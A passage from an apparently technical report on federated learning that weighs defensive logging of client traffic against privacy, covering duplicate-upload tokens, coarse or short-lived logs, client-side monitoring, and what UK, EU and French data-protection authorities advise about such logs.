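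Unlinkable participation therefore takes little computation, but it removes more defensive evidence than any of the other measures. The server cannot keep a reputation score, a miss rate or a baseline of past behaviour for a client it cannot recognise, or use participation records to work out which clients harm the model. An operator who discovers an attack may not know whose credential to cancel.

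The server can still reject duplicate uploads if each client's software computes a token from its secret key and the round number. Two uploads by the same client in one round carry the same token, while tokens from different rounds look unrelated. This prevents a client from having several updates counted in one round, but not from sending a poisoned update in every round.

### Collecting less

An operator who needs some of these signals can, for example, record coarse values instead of a detailed history of each client. If the log rounds training times down to the nearest ten seconds, the hospital's 25 and 27.5 seconds both become 20, which hides the growth in its dataset. A client that replies after half a second still stands out. A log with one duration and one byte count per round also holds much less detail than the packet statistics that the fingerprinting attacks used. A log this coarse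 would not show subtler signs, such as a group of fake clients whose replies always arrive within a second of one another.

The server could also delete records early. The cumulative sum test needs only a client's previous total and its latest measurement, so the server can delete each measurement as soon as it has updated the total. This leaves one number per client instead of a history of when the client was online. But if the test raises an alarm, neither the operator nor an honest client can check whether a bad connection caused it. Keeping the detailed records for a few weeks, and longer only for clients under investigation, would be a reasonable compromise.

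The client can also analyse its own traffic and report only the result. A hospital's machine might check every outgoing connection against a short list of permitted addresses and tell the operator only that it found an unknown one, so no list of connections leaves the hospital. This works well against malware that has not taken over the monitoring software, but not against a malicious owner, who can turn the monitor off or report that all is well. Checks for flooding, early replies and duplicate sessions must run at the server or on the network.

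### What data-protection authorities say

Several of the signals in a traffic log can be personal data. In *What are identifiers and related factors?*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists IP addresses, hardware addresses and device fingerprints among the identifiers that may qualify. It warns that organisations can combine them to build profiles of people. A log of when a home phone connects is therefore much more likely to be personal data than a log of a hospital gateway's address. The hospital's log could also qualify if it identifies the employee who ran the job.

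*Federated Learning* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data-protection authority, identifies three places where personal data may be present: the training data on each device, the updates that devices exchange, and the models. It does not discuss traffic metadata. It advises looking for statistical anomalies in the updates to detect poisoning, and its advice on confidentiality includes secure aggregation, which hides those updates from the server.

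The ICO's guidance, *Federated learning*, which is under review after a change in UK law, has a similar gap. It recommends TLS to prevent eavesdropping, but both fingerprinting attacks worked on encrypted traffic. It also recommends differential privacy to hide whether a person took part in training. Adding noise to updates can hide this from someone who studies the model, but anyone watching the network can still see the phone upload.

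France's authority, the CNIL, gives more concrete advice on logs in general. CNIL (2021) recommends keeping them for six months to a year, which it considers long enough to identify most breaches without building up a store of data that attackers could steal or the organisation could misuse. It also suggests writing logs to separate equipment that prevents earlier entries from being overwritten, which would help if an intruder took over a federated learning server. The advice covers application logs, which would include a server's record of logins and uploads, but excludes logs from network equipment, such as a router's packet capture.

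Six months of records is enough for only some of the tests. A rule based on five alarms in 20 rounds needs about five months of records from a hospital that trains every week, but ten months from a phone that takes part twice a month.
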